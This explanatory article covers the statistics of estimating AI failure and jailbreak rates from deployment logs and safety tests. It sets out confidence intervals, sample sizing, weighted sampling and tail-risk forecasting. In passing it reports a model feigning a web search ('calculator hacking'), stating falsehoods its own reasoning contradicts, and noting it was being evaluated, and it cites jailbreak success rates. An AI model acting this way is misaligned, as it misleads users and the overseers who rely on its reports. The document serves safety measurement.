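# Estimating how often AI failures and jailbreaks occur from deployment logs

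## What does a failure rate from a deployment log measure?

A deployment log is a record of an AI system's conversations with real users, or of agent sessions in which the system uses software tools to carry out tasks for them. Companies that run chatbots such as ChatGPT search their logs for replies that went wrong, or for users who seem to be in trouble, and publish the count as a rate, such as the number per 100,000 replies or the percentage of weekly users. Outside researchers do the same with the few public collections of real conversations.

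Tests before release are a poor way to estimate how often a model fails in real use. In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) explain that developers run most of these tests in controlled settings that leave out the variety of real use, and that a model can respond differently to the same input on different occasions. They also describe validated methods and common terminology for monitoring as being at an early stage. Two published rates may therefore use the same word for different things, so the terms need to be defined first.

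### The terms

A failure mode is a defined kind of unwanted behaviour by the model, and its measured rate depends on that definition. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour in ChatGPT conversations for OpenAI. One of them, "fabricated facts", covers only cases where the model presents something as true although its own written reasoning indicates that it is not. The rate they found for GPT-5.4, 322.3 per 100,000 replies, does not estimate how often the model gets facts wrong, because it excludes false statements that the model's reasoning treats as true.

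A jailbreak is an input meant to make a model produce what its developer trained it to refuse. Sending one is an attempt, which succeeds only if the model then produces the forbidden material. A count of "jailbreaks" that does not separate attempts from successes is close to useless, because a model that refuses every attempt could have the same count as one that complies with every attempt.

Prevalence is the share of units in which a failure or a jailbreak occurs during a stated period. The unit of count is what the analyst counts in the denominator, which can be assistant turns (single replies by the model), conversations, or weekly users. The sampling frame is the set of records that could be sampled after all exclusions. The judge is the classifier or language model that labels whether each record shows the failure.

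### From traffic to a published rate

Williams and colleagues report a rate of 13.7 per 100,000 assistant turns for disallowed depictions of graphic violence or physical injury by GPT-5.4 Thinking. Measuring this rate starts with production traffic, which is all the use that a released system receives. ChatGPT's consumer plans alone accounted for about 2.6 billion messages a day in June 2025, according to *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025).

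The sampling frame included only part of this traffic. The researchers started with conversations from users who allow OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. They then excluded Temporary Chats (which are not saved to the user's history), conversations by OpenAI employees, and all traffic from ChatGPT Enterprise, the coding product Codex, and the API that outside software uses to reach the model. They also excluded conversations with file attachments because the processing software could not handle them.

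They drew about 700,000 conversations from that frame, dated 12 to 26 March 2026. Another OpenAI model, GPT-5 Thinking, judged them using a fixed written instruction for each kind of misbehaviour, and labelled only the last assistant turn it was shown. The rate is the number of flagged turns divided by the number of turns examined. In a sample of 700,000, a rate of 13.7 per 100,000 corresponds to about 96 flagged turns.

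The figure describes a filtered slice of ChatGPT traffic over two weeks, as labelled by one judge. Williams and colleagues make two qualifications that headlines usually omit. They say their estimates are most representative of the filtered slice, and that the reported rates are outputs of measurement procedures that have passed validation but may be imperfect.

### Three ways to be wrong

The most familiar reason a rate is unreliable is that it comes from too few records, or from records that are not independent. Another sample of the same size from the same two weeks could easily have contained 85 or 105 flagged replies instead of 96. If many of the flagged replies came from conversations with a few users, the sample also holds less information than its size suggests.

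Wrong labels are a separate problem. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) gives every reply two labels, each equal to 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. One comes from an expensive "oracle", such as a human expert, and the other from the judge. The true failure rate is the average of the oracle's labels over all replies. A log normally yields the average of the judge's labels, which differs from the true rate unless the judge makes no mistakes or its mistakes cancel out. It can also be hard to find an oracle, because experts disagree. When clinicians rated ChatGPT's replies to people in distress for OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), they agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time.

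The March 2026 sample excluded customers on the Enterprise plan and anyone who had refused the use of their data. If these people encounter failures more or less often than other users, the rate is off by an amount that nobody can calculate from the sample.

A confidence interval, the range that analysts report around an estimate, normally reflects only sampling error. For the violence rate, the standard formula for independent records gives a standard error of about 1.4 per 100,000 and a 95% interval of roughly 11 to 16 per 100,000. The paper's error bars also reflect only sampling error, and show one standard error computed from the sample size. Four times as many conversations would halve the width of the interval, but would not reduce the errors that arise when the judge misclassifies fiction as a violation or when users are excluded from the log. A rate from a very large log can therefore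 have a narrow interval and still be badly wrong.

### Users and messages: the figures of October 2025

The best-known rates from a deployment log are probably those OpenAI published on 27 October 2025 about ChatGPT users in distress. The company estimated that about 0.07% of the users active in a given week, and 0.01% of messages, showed possible signs of mental health emergencies related to psychosis or mania. The estimates were 0.15% of weekly users and 0.05% of messages for suicide, and 0.15% of weekly users and 0.03% of messages for heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT.

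Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* relates these small percentages to a user base of more than 800 million people a week. Of 800 million people, 0.07% is 560,000 and 0.15% is 1.2 million. One person can show signs of more than one kind of risk, so adding the three user percentages together would count some people more than once.

Why should the share of users be seven times the share of messages? A user enters the count for the week with a single flagged message, however many ordinary messages they also send. The arithmetic is easy to follow with the figures of Chatterji and colleagues, who give 18 billion messages a week from 700 million users in July 2025, or about 26 messages each. Take a million such users. They send some 26 million messages, of which 0.01%, about 2,600, show signs of psychosis or mania. At 0.07%, the users who show such signs number 700.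 That makes between three and four flagged messages per flagged user, among all the other things those people wrote that week. In general:

message rate = user rate × (flagged messages per flagged user ÷ messages per average user)

The result is rough because it assumes that both sources count messages in the same way and that habits did not change between July and October. Rounding also matters, because a published 0.01% could be anything from 0.005% to 0.015%, which gives a range of about two to six flagged messages per flagged user. Still, the signs cluster in a small number of people. If each of the 2,600 messages had come from a different person, 0.26% of users would have shown signs, almost four times the published share.

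Both units are legitimate because they answer different questions. The share of users helps estimate how many people might need a crisis line, while the share of messages measures how often the model faces a situation it must handle well. A person who writes all day counts far more toward the share of messages than a person who writes once. The share of users also depends on the length of the period, which a message rate does not inherently do. Over a month, the share of users would rise if different people showed signs in different weeks, but would hardly change if they were the same people each time. A figure such as "0.07% of users" is therefore incomplete without "in a given week".

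The two suicide figures also use different definitions. The 0.15% is the share of users whose conversations include explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. The 0.05% is the share of messages with explicit or implicit indicators of suicidal ideation or intent, and ideation, meaning thoughts of suicide, is a much wider category than planning. The same arithmetic gives between eight and nine flagged messages per flagged user, but that result is meaningless because some of the messages come from people outside the 0.15%. The share of users who meet the wider definition could be anywhere from 0.15% to about 1.3%, which is the share if every flagged message had a different author.

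OpenAI warns that because these conversations are so rare, small differences in measurement can significantly affect all of these estimates, and that the estimates may change materially as its definitions, its methods and its users' behaviour change. A shift of one user in 10,000 would change the psychosis figure by a seventh and the headcount by 80,000. Part of the difficulty is false alarms, which can outnumber true cases when the condition is rare. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) reports that ChatGPT had more than one billion weekly users by September 2026. Updating the headcount to 700,000 on that basis would assume that the share had stayed the same over a year in which the models, the users and quite possibly the measurement all changed.

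These percentages measure the prevalence of a condition among users, not how often the model failed, since ChatGPT may have responded to those users well or badly. OpenAI also reported that replies falling short of its standards dropped by 65% in difficult mental health conversations, 65% in conversations about self-harm and suicide, and about 80% in those about emotional reliance. These are relative changes, so a 65% reduction could be a fall from 20% to 7% or from 2% to 0.7%.

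The missing denominator cannot be taken from another study, even one from the same company. Williams and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 encouraged harmful emotional reliance in 32.1 of every 100,000 replies. In the other study, 0.03% of messages in October 2025, or 30 per 100,000, showed signs of emotional attachment. Dividing the first figure by the second would give a failure rate of 107%. The studies looked at different models in different months, and one judge labelled replies while the other looked for signs of attachment.

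### Rates in use and scores on hard prompts

The same October 2025 page contains much more alarming percentages. On a test of more than 1,000 challenging mental health conversations, OpenAI scored the previous GPT-5 model as compliant with its standards only 27% of the time, compared with 92% for the updated model. The scores rose from 77% to 91% for self-harm and suicide, and from 50% to 97% for emotional reliance.

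A score of 27% does not mean that ChatGPT mishandled 73% of such conversations in ordinary use. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which reports closely matching scores for mental health and emotional reliance, explains that the company built these tests around cases in which its existing models were not yet giving ideal responses, and that the error rates are not representative of average production traffic. The old model scored badly partly because the test cases were chosen from those where it, or models like it, had already failed.

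This kind of selection can also distort measured improvements. On the mental health test, the failure rate fell from 73% to 8%, a cut of 89%, while the estimated cut in production traffic was 65%. On the emotional reliance test the cut was 94%, compared with about 80% in traffic. On the self-harm test it was 61%, slightly less than the 65% in traffic. We should expect some exaggeration when cases are chosen for past failures, because failures are partly due to chance, and a second try at the same prompt will sometimes succeed even if the model hasn't improved.

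Williams and colleagues compare GPT-5.4's failure rates in use with its failures on "Challenging Prompts", OpenAI's standing collection of real prompts that had previously led a model to misbehave. Their figures suggest that there is no conversion factor between the two.

| Disallowed content | Rate in use, per 100,000 replies | Failures on Challenging Prompts | Test rate divided by rate in use |
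|---|---|---|---|
| Violence | 13.7 | 16.9% | about 1,230 |
| Harassment | 63.4 | 21.0% | about 330 |
| Hate | 39.0 | 5.7% | about 150 |
| Sexual content | 110.2 | 6.7% | about 60 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 11.4 | 0.0% | 0 |
| Extremism | 4.6 | 0.0% | 0 |

The categories also rank differently on the hard prompts than in use. Violence failures are more than twice as common as sexual content failures on the hard prompts, but in use sexual content failures are eight times as common as violence failures. For extremism, the test found no failures in any of four successive models, while the rate in use rose from 0.1 to 4.6 per 100,000 between GPT-5 and GPT-5.4. Across the three changes of model, a rate in use moved by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The failure rate on the hard prompts moved in the same direction in seven of them, about as many as expected by chance.

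Hard tests are still useful, though their results should be kept separate from failure rates measured in deployment logs. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) acknowledges that a failure occurring once in ten million conversations is unlikely to appear in a sample of a million, even if the sample is representative. For rare, serious failures, it makes more sense to construct the situation and see what the model does. Transluce, an AI research organisation, did this in August 2026 with more than 50,000 simulated conversations between users in crisis and 77 model variants. OpenAI's own MentalHealthBench, published a month later, consists of 1,215 synthetic conversations, of which 28.3% are emergencies. OpenAI warns that the mix of topics does not match how often they come up in ChatGPT, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI pone a prueba las respuestas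 de la IA sobre salud mental*.

Results of this sort are conditional, because they measure how often the model fails when a particular situation arises. Jailbreak tests also measure a conditional rate. In the OpenAI addendum, testers inserted known jailbreaks into requests that the model should refuse, and the GPT-5 model of August 2025 produced disallowed content in 7.4% of the tests about non-violent crime. Estimating prevalence from that rate also requires knowing how often users make such attempts and whether their attempts resemble those in the test. If, hypothetically, one conversation in 1,000 contained an attempt and 7.4% of attempts succeeded, successful jailbreaks would occur in 7.4 of every 100,000 conversations. Only a log could show how often users actually make these attempts.

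## How many conversations are needed to estimate a rare failure?

The simplest calculation assumes that the records are independent and that the judge labels every one correctly. Real logs break both assumptions, since many records can come from one user and judges make mistakes, but the assumptions isolate the error due to sample size alone. Under them, precision depends mainly on the number of failures in the sample, and much less on the total number of conversations.

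### Intervals for small counts

Suppose the model fails in a share p of all records and an analyst draws n records at random. The number of failures in the sample, X, follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in n tosses of a biased coin. The sample contains np failures on average, and the estimated rate X/n has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). For a rare failure, 1 − p is close to 1, so the count typically differs from its average by about √(np). If the average is 100 failures, the typical difference is about 10, whether the sample contains 10,000 records or 10 million.

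The textbook 95% interval, also called the Wald interval, puts the estimate p̂ = X/n in place of the unknown p:

p̂ ± 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n)

With 3 failures in 100,000 records, the standard error is 1.7 per 100,000. The usual 95% interval, the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, then runs from −0.4 to 6.4 per 100,000, even though a failure rate can't be negative. With no failures, the interval has zero width, as if the sample had proved that the failure never happens. *Position* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) reports both faults in a real AI evaluation, a test of tool use with only 20 questions.

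Cutting the interval off at zero does not stop it from missing the true rate too often. In *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001) calculated how often the textbook interval contains the true rate when that rate is 0.005. It does so 94.5% of the time in samples of 591 records, close to the intended 95%, but only 79.2% of the time in samples of 592.

One extra record can do this because counts are whole numbers. At 592 records the average count is 2.96 failures. If a sample contains exactly one failure, the upper end of its interval corresponds to 2.958 failures, which is now just too low. About 15% of samples contain exactly one failure, and the extra record makes all of their intervals miss the true rate. Since only the average count matters here, the same drop in coverage occurs at a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 in a log of about 296,000 records.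 Many textbooks advise using the formula only when the average count is at least 5 or 10. Brown and colleagues show that coverage can still fall to 87.5% or lower with a minimum of 5, and to 92.6% or lower with a minimum of 10, however large the sample.

There are three common replacements. The Wilson interval keeps the normal approximation but calculates the standard error separately for each candidate value of p. It contains every p for which the observed rate lies within 1.96 standard errors. Writing z for 1.96, its limits are:

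(X + z²/2 ± z × √(X(1 − X/n) + z²/4)) ÷ (n + z²)

The Clopper-Pearson interval, often called "exact", is calculated directly from binomial probabilities. Its lower limit is the failure rate at which 2.5% of samples would contain at least the observed number of failures, and its upper limit is the rate at which 2.5% would contain at most that number. For 3 failures in 100,000 records, the 95% interval is 0.6 to 8.8 failures per 100,000.

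The Jeffreys interval is Bayesian. It starts from a standard prior distribution for the rate, Beta(½, ½). The data update this prior to Beta(X + ½, n − X + ½), and the interval runs from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile of the updated distribution. Williams and colleagues use the mean of the updated distribution, (X + ½)/(n + 1), instead of the raw rate when they divide one rate by another, because a count of zero would otherwise make some ratios infinite.

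| Failures in 100,000 records | Textbook | Wilson | Clopper-Pearson | Jeffreys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 0 | 0 to 3.8 | 0 to 3.7 | 0 to 2.5 |
| 3 | −0.4 to 6.4 | 1.0 to 8.8 | 0.6 to 8.8 | 0.8 to 8.0 |
| 30 | 19.3 to 40.7 | 21.0 to 42.8 | 20.2 to 42.8 | 20.7 to 42.2 |

Statisticians agree that the textbook interval is the worst of these, but disagree about which is best. Brown and colleagues recommend Wilson or Jeffreys for samples of up to 40. For larger samples they prefer the Agresti-Coull interval, which at the 95% level amounts to adding two failures and two non-failures to the data and then applying the textbook formula. Bowyer and colleagues favour Wilson or a Bayesian interval and consider Clopper-Pearson needlessly wide. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) found that Jeffreys and Wilson scored best on width and coverage together, and the software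 it describes uses Wilson by default. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) favours Agresti-Coull but describes the extra width of Clopper-Pearson as a modest drawback.

Much of this advice comes from work on test scores, which can lie anywhere between 0% and 100%. Bowyer and colleagues, for example, drew their true rates evenly from that range. Failure rates in deployment lie at the extreme low end, where Brown and colleagues report sharp dips in the coverage of both Wilson and Jeffreys. When the expected number of failures in a sample is just under 0.18, a single failure pushes the lower Wilson limit above the true rate, and coverage drops to about 84%. Clopper-Pearson's coverage never falls below 95%, so it is the safer choice for a published rate based on a handful of failures. Wilson or Jeffreys suits a dashboard of many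 rates, where average coverage matters more than the worst case.

With dozens of failures, the choice of confidence interval formula hardly matters. For the 96 violent replies that OpenAI's judge flagged among 700,000, Clopper-Pearson gives an interval of 11.1 to 16.7 per 100,000, and the textbook formula gives 11.0 to 16.5.

### When the sample contains no failures

If the failure rate is p, the chance that n independent records contain no failure is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−np) when p is small. The upper limit for the rate is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%. Solving e^(−np) = 0.05 gives np = −ln 0.05 = 2.996, so the upper limit is about 3/n, a result known as the "rule of three". The Clopper-Pearson limit in the table is higher, at 3.7, because that interval splits its 5% error equally between the two ends, even though the lower limit is zero when no failures are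 observed and the true rate cannot be below zero.

*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* recommends a more general formula that allows other confidence levels. For example, replacing 0.05 with 0.01 in the derivation gives a 99% limit of about 4.6/n.

*Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* traces the rule in the medical literature back to 1975. Regulators have drug companies use it to assign a frequency to side effects discovered only after a drug went on sale. The same article warns that this can make a side effect look more common than it is, because the rule gives an upper limit, not an estimate. An AI developer could cause the same confusion by reporting the limit as a rate. If a failure never appears in 1,000 conversations, its upper limit is 300 per 100,000, close to the 322 per 100,000 that Williams and colleagues measured for fabricated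 facts, the most common of their 20 kinds of misbehaviour.

Larger samples give lower ceilings, but even finding no failures in 700,000 records gives a ceiling of 0.43 per 100,000, which allows about 4,300 failures in every billion replies. Whether a study finds any failures also depends on how thoroughly someone looked for them. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers who see "no serious adverse effects" to ask how thorough the detection methods were, how many patients the study followed, and for how long.

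### Planning the size of a sample

To estimate a rate to within 20%, the interval should reach no further than 0.2p on either side. Setting 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n) equal to 0.2p and solving for n gives:

n = (1.96/0.2)² × (1 − p)/p ≈ 96/p

The sample therefore contains about 96 failures on average (np), whatever the failure rate. With counts this large, the textbook formula is accurate enough for planning. The table shows how many records are needed for several levels of precision and for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

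| True failure rate | At least one failure | Within 50% | Within 20% | Within 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 15,000 | 96,000 | 380,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 150,000 | 960,000 | 3.8 million |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 1.5 million | 9.6 million | 38 million |
| Average number of failures | 3 | 15 | 96 | 384 |

According to *SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026), estimating a rate of 1 in 100,000 with a relative error of 10% takes about 10 million runs. This is close to the 9.6 million in the table because their 10% is one standard error, while the 20% used here is 1.96 standard errors.

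To use the formula, the analyst must first guess the rate that the study is meant to estimate. If the true rate is half the guess, the sample will contain about 48 failures instead of 96, and the margin of error will be 28% of the estimate instead of 20%. A small pilot sample can improve the guess. The analyst can also keep labeling until the sample contains enough failures, provided that they fix the stopping rule in advance and account for it in the calculation.

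In OpenAI's sample of 700,000, 13 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour that Williams and colleagues tracked for GPT-5.4 met this standard, occurring often enough to produce about 96 flagged replies or more. The rarest, in which the model stated in its written reasoning that it was being evaluated, occurred at a rate of 2.2 per 100,000, or in about 15 replies. The Clopper-Pearson interval for that rate is 1.2 to 3.5 per 100,000, so the upper limit is almost three times the lower one.

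Sample size also determines the smallest nonzero rate an analyst can observe. In 200,000 records, a single failure is a rate of 0.5 per 100,000. Williams and colleagues list about 200,000 conversations for the original GPT-5 but report a rate of 0.1 per 100,000 for extremist content, so the denominator of that rate must be larger than the number of conversations they list.

### Failure types that nobody has seen yet

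A log can also contain kinds of failure that nobody has defined and that the judge has no instructions for. One appeared in ChatGPT, where GPT-5.1 used its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search. OpenAI calls this "calculator hacking". In March 2026, before looking at the production data for GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues preregistered the hypothesis that the data contained no new type of misalignment at or above a certain rate. The preregistration, which they amended in April, was part of a wider study of forecasting.

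The threshold depends on four numbers. The sample held about 700,000 records. The researchers assumed their audit would find any new type that occurred at least 10 times in the sample. They allowed for at most 10 new types and accepted a 5% risk of missing any type at or above the threshold.

The first step is to divide the risk among the types. The chance that at least one of several events happens is never greater than the sum of their individual chances. If each of 10 types has at most a 0.5% chance of being missed, the chance of missing at least one is at most 5%.

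The second step is to find the rate θ at which a type has exactly a 0.5% chance of occurring fewer than 10 times:

P(Binomial(700,000, θ) ≤ 9) = 0.05/10 = 0.005

A failure type that occurs an average of 10 times per 700,000 conversations would appear fewer than 10 times in 46% of samples of that size. To reach 10 reliably, it has to average about 20 occurrences, or 2.86 per 100,000 conversations.

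Allowing for 100 types instead of 10 would raise the threshold only to about 3.4 per 100,000. The result depends much more on the assumption that the audit has perfect recall, meaning that it never overlooks a type with 10 or more occurrences. If the audit recognised only half of the occurrences and needed to recognise 10, the threshold would double to 5.7 per 100,000. There is no threshold for a type that the audit cannot recognise at all, such as a deception subtle enough to look like a normal answer.

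There is little evidence of good recall. Williams and colleagues report that their automated audit, applied to a simulated deployment, would have found calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1. They call this limited evidence because it concerns one fairly common behaviour. Their audit of GPT-5.4's production conversations found no new type of failure, so any type the audit can reliably recognise is unlikely to have occurred in more than 2.86 of every 100,000 records. But ten types just below that limit could together account for nearly 29 failures per 100,000.

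### Sampling likely failures more often

With a uniform sample, nearly all of the labelling effort goes into records with nothing wrong in them. A weighted sample reduces this waste. A cheap classifier first scores every record for risk, the analyst draws high-risk records more often, and the judge labels only the records drawn. The raw share of failures in such a sample is far too high, so each failure has to count in inverse proportion to its chance of selection:

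estimated rate = (1/N) × Σ yᵢ/πᵢ

Here N is the number of records in the log, and the sum runs over the sampled records. The label yᵢ is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, and πᵢ is record i's chance of being sampled. A failure with a one-in-four chance of being sampled counts as four failures if it is sampled and zero if it is not, so on average it counts as one. The estimate is therefore correct on average even if the classifier is poor, as long as every record has a known, nonzero chance of being sampled.

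A hypothetical log of 1,000,000 conversations contains 1,000 failures, a rate of 100 per 100,000. A classifier that needs little compute flags 10,000 of the conversations, and these contain 800 of the failures. The other 200 are among the 990,000 unflagged conversations. The budget is enough to label 10,000 conversations.

Suppose the analyst labels 2,500 flagged conversations, sampled at a rate of 1 in 4, and 7,500 unflagged ones, sampled at 1 in 132, and finds 200 failures in the first group and 2 in the second. Weighting each failure by the inverse of its sampling rate gives an estimated total of 200 × 4 + 2 × 132 = 1,064, or 106 per 100,000 conversations. Without the weights, 202 failures in 10,000 labeled conversations would give a rate of 2%, about twenty times too high.

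| How the 10,000 labels are divided | Average failures in the sample | Standard error, per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform sample | 10 | 31 |
| 2,500 flagged, 7,500 unflagged | 202 | 17 |
| 9,000 flagged, 1,000 unflagged | 720 | 44 |

The second design is about as precise as a uniform sample of 34,000 conversations. The third design yields by far the most failures but is the least precise. Each unflagged conversation has a weight of 990, so a single failure among them adds 99 per 100,000 to the estimate. About 82% of such samples contain no unflagged failures, and their estimates are near 80 per 100,000. The interval calculated from one of these samples would be roughly 78 to 82, which is narrow but excludes the true rate of 100.

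Large weights raise the variance and can also cause the calculated interval to understate it. The usual diagnostic is the effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², where w is the weight of each labeled record. It equals the number of labels when all weights are the same and shrinks as they become more unequal. It isn't a complete check, because it doesn't show whether the failures are among the records with large weights.

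The social media company Pinterest has run a system of this kind every day for more than a year. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe how it estimates the share of all views that go to content violating a given policy. The unit of count is a view, so a post that a million people see matters far more than one that nobody sees. The chance of drawing a post depends on its number of views C and its risk score s, in proportion to:

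C^ν × (s^γ + ε)

The exponents ν and γ control how strongly views and risk affect a post's chance of being sampled. The small constant ε keeps that chance above zero for posts with very low scores. Posts with no score yet receive a stand-in, such as the day's median, so they can be sampled too. A language model labels the sampled posts, and human reviewers check a random subset of its labels. The estimate is the weighted number of violating views divided by the weighted number of all views, with a 95% interval.

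Sampling by risk score as well as views, rather than by views alone, raised the share of violations in the sample by factors of 6.0, 11.4 and 10.8 in three policy areas. With 10,000 to 100,000 labels a day, the system can typically detect a change of 5% to 6.5% relative to the average rate. Dobi and colleagues keep the rates confidential, so outsiders cannot tell how rare the violations are.

Because of the weights, the estimate should stay correct on average even if a new version of the risk model scores posts badly, though the interval should widen. Pinterest checks this by comparing results from the old and new versions. But Dobi and colleagues warn that when violations are very rare, a few posts with large weights can dominate a day's estimate. They also find that in many policy areas, daily variation comes less from sampling error than from labelling decisions and changes in the mix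 of topics, which more labels would not fix.

For an AI company, the main difficulty in copying this design is the risk score. Pinterest has safety models trained on known kinds of violation. A classifier trained on known failures would probably give an unfamiliar failure a low score, so the sample would rarely include it and would give it a very large weight when it did, as in the third design above.

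### Failures rarer than any affordable sample

If a failure occurs once in a billion conversations, a log of 100 million would probably contain no examples of it, and weighting the conversations differently would not help. Because a model's replies to the same query vary, researchers therefore run each query many times to measure its risk. If a query produces a harmful reply once in 10,000 attempts, a single safe reply in the log is almost no evidence that the query is safe.

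In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) show how many failures a single run can miss. They sent 313 harmful requests, with no jailbreak added, to five small open models. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it replied once to each, but gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them when it replied 10,000 times to each.

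Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use such probabilities to predict what will happen among many more queries than anyone has tested. They call the chance that a query produces the unwanted behaviour its elicitation probability. Most of the danger usually lies in the few queries with the highest values. Let Q(n) be the value that only one query in n exceeds. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record highs and lows, suggests that for large n:

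−ln Q(n) = c × n^(−k)

The researchers estimate the constants c and k by fitting a straight line, on logarithmic scales, to the ten highest elicitation probabilities in the test set, and then extend the line.

Suppose, as an invented example, that Q is one in a million for n = 100 and one in 10,000 for n = 1,000. −ln Q has then fallen from 13.8 to 9.2, or two thirds of its earlier value. If each further tenfold increase in n multiplies it by two thirds again, Q will be about 0.2% for n = 10,000 and 1.7% for n = 100,000. The worst of 100,000 queries should therefore produce the behaviour about once in 60 attempts, although no tested query came close to that rate. The forecast is sensitive to small errors in the data. If the second value had been one in 20,000, the prediction for 100,000 queries would have been 0.6% instead of 1.7%.

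Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information generated by another model. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecasts fell within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and were too low 34% of the time. A simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries was too low 72% of the time. When they used 1,000 queries to forecast the chance that at least one reply in the whole deployment shows the behaviour, the average error was 1.3 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 20. Forecasts this rough can distinguish a negligible risk from a serious one but are too imprecise to support a published rate.

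The forecast can be wrong for several reasons. Ten queries determine the line, so another test set of the same size could give a different forecast. The test set may also be too small to reach the region where the formula holds. Jones and colleagues also assume that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution, though they acknowledge that attackers adapt to the model they face. Their experiments extrapolate by at most three orders of magnitude, but going from OpenAI's sample of 700,000 conversations to the 18 billion messages that ChatGPT users sent each week in mid-2025 would require more than four.

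Jones and colleagues mostly measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, because measuring the probability of any harmful answer takes many runs. Angell and colleagues reduce the number of runs with importance sampling, which applies weighted sampling to the model's replies. They add a vector to the model's internal activations that makes harmful replies more likely, and sample from this unsafe version. They then weight each harmful reply by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe one. Their results matched those of direct sampling but required 10 to 20 times fewer replies, and 500 replies were enough to estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000.

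Heavy weights are a danger here too, as they are in a log. The unsafe version may produce one kind of harmful reply very often and almost never produce another kind that the original model does give. Replies of the second kind then have very large weights, and a sample that happens to contain none of them gives an estimate that is too low. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) calls this problem under-coverage. Long replies make it worse, because the weight is a product of one ratio for every token (a word or part of a word), so small mismatches multiply.

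Building the unsafe version can also require examples of the failure, which are hard to get when the failure is rare. Yang and colleagues avoid needing examples by using a substitute signal to train the model towards the event, and they adjust the training whenever the sampling weights become unstable. They tested the method on more than 300 events with independently estimated probabilities, some as low as one in a billion. For events rarer than one in 10 million in the small model GPT-2, 95% of estimates typically fell within a factor of about 16 of the reference value. These were artificial events in models of at most 2.6 billion parameters, so the method's accuracy for real failures of a large commercial model is unknown.

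Even a perfect estimate for one query is a poor guide to a deployment, because the chance of failure depends heavily on the query's wording. When Angell and colleagues had another model reword their requests without adversarial intent, the estimated chance of a harmful answer often changed by several orders of magnitude. For one request to Microsoft's Phi-4, it rose from 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in 1,000. They also used some of the rewordings to predict the worst case among the rest, with good results. But they split the rewordings at random, so the "unseen" requests were largely new versions of requests already tested, whereas real users also bring requests that nobody has tested. The method requires the model's weights, which outside researchers do not have for ChatGPT or Claude.

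Some versions of subset simulation work without that access. The method splits a rare event into a chain of more common ones. For example, it first estimates how often replies exceed 1,000 tokens, then how often they exceed 2,000 among queries whose replies exceeded 1,000, and so on. If each of five steps has a probability of 1 in 10, the rare event has a probability of 1 in 100,000. Wang and colleagues estimate that 20,000 samples per step would be enough, or 100,000 in total instead of 10 million.

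In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) applied the technique to estimate how often GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 produce extremely long replies. The prompts came from a mathematical procedure that turns random numbers into strings of tokens, and the estimates varied substantially with the choice of procedure. They state that their probabilities are reference values for comparing models, not estimates of how often such replies occur in deployment.

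Wang and colleagues come closer to real deployment conditions by modelling a population of users in which a given fraction is hostile, and estimating the chance of a successful jailbreak per turn. Their estimates differed from reference values by 2.6% on average, although the reference values were uncertain by about 28%. The analyst has to supply the hostile fraction, and the 2.6% figure covers only populations in which at least one user in 1,000 is hostile.

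## What if the conversations are not independent?

The intervals and sample sizes above assume that one record gives no information about the next, but in a real log it often does. Someone who dislikes an answer may send the same request ten more times. Hundreds of people may copy a prompt from a website and send it. A script may send thousands of messages that follow one template and differ only in the text to translate or summarise. A news story or a model update can change everyone's conversations in the same week. Statisticians call such groups of related records clusters. If the records in a cluster tend to fail or succeed together, a log of a million records can hold as little information about the failure rate as a few thousand independent ones.

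Spreading a user's records over several months does not make them independent, because people's habits persist. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) followed 11,905 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot chatbot over six months of 2024 and found that individuals changed little. The user population as a whole changed about three times as much, mainly because new users arrived with different habits.

### The design effect

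Suppose a sample contains K users with m records each. Let σ² be the variance of one record's label, and ρ the correlation between the labels of two records from the same user. The number of failures from one user then has the variance:

mσ² + m(m − 1)ρσ² = mσ² × (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

The first term is the variance for m independent records. The second adds the covariance ρσ² once for each of the m(m − 1) ordered pairs of records. If the users are independent of one another, the variance of the overall failure rate is the sum over K users divided by (Km)²:

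σ²/(Km) × (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

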